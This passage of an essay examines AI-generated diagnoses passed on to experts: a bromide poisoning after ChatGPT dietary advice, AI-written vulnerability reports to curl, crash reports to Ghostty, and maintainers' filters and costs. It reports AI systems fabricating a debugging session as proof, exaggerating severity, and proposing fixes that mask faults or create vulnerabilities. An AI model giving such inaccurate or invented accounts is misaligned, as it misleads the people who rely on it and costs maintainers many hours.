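Stories like these become known because they ended well. If one in a million of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day made a discovery like this, there would be about 14,600 such discoveries a year, more than enough for a company to publicize. People rarely write about patients who asked for a rare-disease test that came back negative. Stories of harm are selected too, because lawsuits and hospital admissions attract more attention than uneventful outcomes.

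Doctors can correct AI advice only if patients tell them about it. In 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* described a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He said he took no medicines or supplements. He did not explain until he had improved that he had been replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months, after consulting ChatGPT about how to cut chloride from his diet. The bromide had poisoned him. He was following dietary advice, not a diagnosis, but a doctor or pharmacist could have warned him if he had asked one before buying it.

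Patients who do bring the AI's answer can still affect the doctor's judgment by mentioning it too early. In the Pakistan trial, doctors who saw some wrong AI recommendations made worse diagnoses than those who saw only correct ones. The trial didn't involve patients bringing AI diagnoses, but a diagnosis that a patient brings is also an AI recommendation that the doctor hears before the examination. A patient can reduce the risk by describing the symptoms in their own words before mentioning the AI's suggestion. The doctor can then still consider a possibility that might not have come to mind.

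The doctor also has to spend part of a short appointment on the suggestion. One blood test may rule out a thyroid disorder, but many conditions have no single test that excludes them, so a mistaken idea can take up much of the appointment. Software maintainers have kept unusually detailed records of the time they spend on mistaken suggestions.

### Worthless reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and billions of devices contain it. From 2019, the project paid people who reported vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. By mid-2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them.

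AI made it easy to produce a plausible vulnerability report. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), on the blog daniel.haxx.se, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg wrote that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written reports. Only about 5% of all submissions described a real vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one such worthless report. The function it named did not exist, the crash did not happen, and an AI had made up the debugging session offered as proof. The sender could have found this out without understanding curl, by trying to reproduce the crash.

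Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team each spent half an hour to three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. Only one in 20 reports described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent at least 30 hours to find each one. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and eight reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote.

The reward attracted some of these people, but Stenberg thought many sincerely believed they were helping, so he doubted that removing the reward would be enough to stop them.

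### How the reports changed in 2026

At the start of February 2026, curl ended the rewards and moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, to the code-hosting site GitHub. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that only eight reports arrived that month, one of them genuine. The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that the team wanted to publish invalid reports, marked as invalid, for the sake of openness, and GitHub had no way to do this.

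The reports that followed were much better and far more numerous.

| Period | Reports received | Share that were genuine vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| February 2026, on GitHub | Eight in the month | One of the eight |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One week in October 2026 | About ten a day | Not stated |
| November 2026, one AI scan | 45 at once | 11% |

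In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) declared the problem of worthless reports over. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that all the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI. He described them as typically accurate and no longer called them slop.

Ending the rewards may have discouraged the worst reporters, but better AI probably explains more of the improvement. In an informal poll in April, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend, even though these projects had not all dropped a reward at the same time.

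AI also became good at writing reproducers, which are small programs or instructions that trigger a fault. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a vulnerability, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. A maintainer can run a reproducer to see whether the fault occurs, but this doesn't show whether the fault is a vulnerability. That depends on how people use curl and what an attacker could realistically do. Stenberg thinks AI is still bad at judging this, and that human reporters are too.

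A scan in November 2026 showed how often the AI misjudged it. Anthropic runs a service, OSS Scanner, that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source software, and curl had signed up for it. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes an automated email that announced 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The team classified them as follows:

| The team's verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
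| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The AI had therefore found a real fault in 41 of the 45 cases but had usually exaggerated how dangerous it was. This was partly because curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. The completely wrong finding was the most dangerous, because its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

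The findings came by automated email, so maintainers received the AI's diagnosis with nothing added by a person. Someone who forwards such a finding without running the reproducer or adding an observation gives maintainers nothing more. Stenberg also noticed that these faults were mostly theoretical. Users report a problem because curl did something they didn't want, whereas AI tends to find faults that no user has run into.

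Theoretical faults can still be worth fixing. A developer of the program HAProxy, commenting on Stenberg's April post, argued that an old and harmless bug can become exploitable when somebody adds a new feature. The same scanner also led to the discovery of one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, according to an October 2026 post on daniel.haxx.se. In rare conditions, a malicious server could make curl run the attacker's code during an upload. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the vulnerability and included a complete environment for the curl team to reproduce the attack. Stenberg highly praised this report, although he generally finds AI-written reports far too long.

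It is hard to know how many of curl's reporters were non-experts passing on an AI diagnosis, since some are professional security researchers. But in the *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, Stenberg wrote that some people who submit AI-assisted code changes seem not to understand them. He suspects this is why they answer the maintainers with long AI-written explanations.

### Three crashes in Ghostty

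David Crespo, a web developer at the computer company Oxide, reported three faults in code he didn't understand, and all three were real. He used Ghostty, a terminal program for typing commands to a computer, and it had crashed several times. Crespo had never written any Zig, the programming language Ghostty uses, or examined a crash dump, the file that records what a program was doing when it failed.

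He explained what he did to Leventhal and Cantrill on their podcast, *Oxide and Friends*. He found no discussion of the same crashes on Ghostty's GitHub page. He then gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the location of the crash dump and a tool for reading it. The AI traced each crash to a place in the code and wrote a report. Ghostty's maintainers confirmed all three faults and fixed them.

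Crespo could partly check one diagnosis himself. The code clearly used the wrong variable, probably because a programmer had copied a line and forgotten to change the name. He found another fault much harder to reason about. The program failed to take a lock, which stops two parts of a program from using the same data at once. He says he didn't know enough to evaluate one report. He sent it anyway because "it sounds so good that I cannot hold it back", and told the maintainers that he was unsure and that an AI had done the work.

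Crespo was unsettled by how little he felt he had contributed, but he may have contributed more than he thought. He was an expert in a nearby field, and years of programming had taught him what a plausible bug looks like, where to find a crash dump and what maintainers need to know. He also recalls that the AI may have suggested one or two things that didn't sound real to him, which a person who had never programmed might have sent too.

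The most important difference from the worthless curl reports was that Ghostty really had crashed. Even if all three diagnoses had been wrong, the maintainers would have learned of three crashes and could have asked for the files. In the curl example, the maintainers had no crash to investigate once the diagnosis proved wrong. Crespo nevertheless accepted that a wrong diagnosis from him would only have created work. He had himself been furious when somebody sent a bad AI-written report to a project he knew well.

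Three successful reports from one careful engineer show that a person can usefully pass on a diagnosis they can't evaluate, provided that the problem is real, the person admits what they don't know, and the receiver can check the cause. These three cases cannot show how often such reports are right.

### Sending the observation without the diagnosis

Armin Ronacher would prefer most people to leave the AI diagnosis out of their reports to Pi, a tool for programming with AI. In *Building Pi With Pi* (Ronacher, 2026), the post quoted at the start, he says the AI-written text in these reports often includes wrong guesses at the cause, examples that don't isolate the fault, and suggestions for changing the wrong code. He considers this "worse than no diagnosis".

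One reason is that Pi's developers use AI too. They give each report to an AI agent and ask it to reproduce the problem, inspect the code and propose a fix. If the report includes a confident but wrong diagnosis, the agent tends to treat it as evidence and search in the wrong place. The developers have told the agent not to trust any analysis in a report and to do its own, but Ronacher says this doesn't fully work. Lopez and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave medical AIs a simulated doctor's mistaken notes.

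A wrong diagnosis can also lead to a fix that hides the fault. Suppose Pi crashes because a file recording an earlier session contains bad data. An AI will often stop the crash by changing the program to tolerate bad data. Ronacher usually wants to find out why Pi wrote bad data and make that impossible. A user who tries the AI's fix sees that the crash has stopped and may conclude that the diagnosis was right.

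Ronacher does not object to people using AI to understand a problem, but he suggests they put the AI's analysis in a separate comment and say so if they don't know the cause or if their example is a guess. Anyone can do this, since it only requires separating what they saw from what the AI told them.

Following it too strictly would mean losing some useful diagnoses. Crespo's diagnoses saved Ghostty's maintainers some work, and Bannon's doctor might not have ordered an antibody test if she had described only her symptoms. A diagnosis is most useful to someone who has not already thought of it and can easily test it. Ronacher gains little from a user's AI diagnosis because he can run the same kind of AI himself, with a better understanding of the code. A doctor with a good medical AI would be in a similar position.

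### Filters before the expert

Maintainers have also tried to reduce the number of bad reports and code changes that reach them. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, began in 2025 by requiring contributors to disclose AI use. He used to receive a bad code change about once every six months, but with AI it felt like one every other week, according to *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, an interview published by SpecStory, which sells software for recording AI coding sessions. Within weeks of the new rule, about half of all proposed changes came with a disclosure.

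Disclosure helps a maintainer judge how much care a contribution needs, but it doesn't reduce the number of contributions. In February 2026, Hashimoto released Vouch, a system that does. According to his description, which Willison quotes, people can't contribute unless someone in the project has vouched for them, and contributors can "denounce" very bad users to block them. Each project decides who can vouch for whom and on what grounds.

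Vouch relies on evidence about the person who passes on a diagnosis. A maintainer can learn that a trusted colleague considers the sender careful without reading the proposed change. This works best for people who contribute repeatedly. A user who has found one serious fault and has no connection to the project will have no one to vouch for them, however good their evidence is.

Pi's figures give an idea of how many useful contributions a strict filter could lose. The project automatically closes all reports and code changes from new contributors, and a maintainer then reopens the good ones. Over 90 days, Ronacher counted 2,504 automatic closures. Maintainers reopened 17% of them, and the useful share rises to 26% when it includes reports that stayed closed but led to a code change. If nobody had looked at the closed contributions, the project would have lost about 650 useful ones. But about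 three quarters of the closures needed no further work. Only 8% of the closed code changes became part of Pi, so users were better at pointing out problems than at fixing them.

curl limits quantity. In October 2026, it began allowing each contributor only two open code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. This gives people a reason to finish one change properly before sending another. It requires no judgment of who is competent, so a newcomer with a single good idea is unaffected.

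An AI can also read the reports first. Hashimoto sends new Ghostty reports to an AI agent most mornings and finds that it succeeds with 10% to 20% of them. Rain Paharia, an engineer who works with Crespo, has given Opus 4.5 a bug report and asked whether the bug is real. This takes little time, but an AI filter could make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the report. Running the reproducer avoids that problem, because whether the program crashes doesn't depend on what either AI concluded.

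### Who pays for the check

An expert's time can be worth spending even on reports that are usually wrong. Suppose a report is right with probability p, checking it costs C, and acting on a correct one brings a benefit B. Checking is worthwhile on average only if

p > C/B

When 5% of curl's reports were genuine, checking them was worthwhile only if a vulnerability was worth more than 20 times the cost of checking one report. At 15%, that fell to about seven times. A filter raises the share of reports that are genuine (p), much as the threshold for tuberculosis scores raises the share of laboratory tests that find the disease. A reproducer lowers the cost of checking each report (C). The value of a genuine report (B) is likely to be higher if a user has run into the problem, because the fix will help somebody.

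The sender doesn't bear C, and with AI, writing a report takes almost no effort. Stenberg's slides quote the company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a large business program. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review each finding for half an hour would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much, not including any fixes.

The number of reports also matters, even if every one is worth checking. According to a post on daniel.haxx.se from before the summer of 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day. At seven reports a week, with 15% of them genuine, it received about one genuine vulnerability a week, compared with about one every ten weeks at the rates of early 2025. Users were better off, but the team had at least three and a half times as many reports to check. The better reports also took longer, because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense quickly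 but has to study a plausible claim. Stenberg's slides give a range of hours to days per issue.

Stenberg was working about 50 hours a week on curl, and his wife told him for the first time that this worried her. He was also concerned about his colleagues. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), the project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers who paid for support. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) records no emergency during the month, though Stenberg could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited from the pause.

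The break reduced the number of reports only briefly. After receiving about ten reports a day for a week in October, the project decided to handle all low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that anyone could help assess and fix them. Attackers can now read about these vulnerabilities before most users have the fix. The team accepted that risk because the vulnerabilities are minor and it could no longer check everything alone.

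An emergency department can't close for July or ask the public to help assess its patients. If chatbots sent it many more people who turned out to be well, seriously ill patients would wait longer. A tuberculosis programme can raise its threshold for testing when the laboratory is overloaded, though it will then miss more cases. Nobody sets such a threshold for all the chatbots that people consult at home, so a hospital has little control over how many patients they send.
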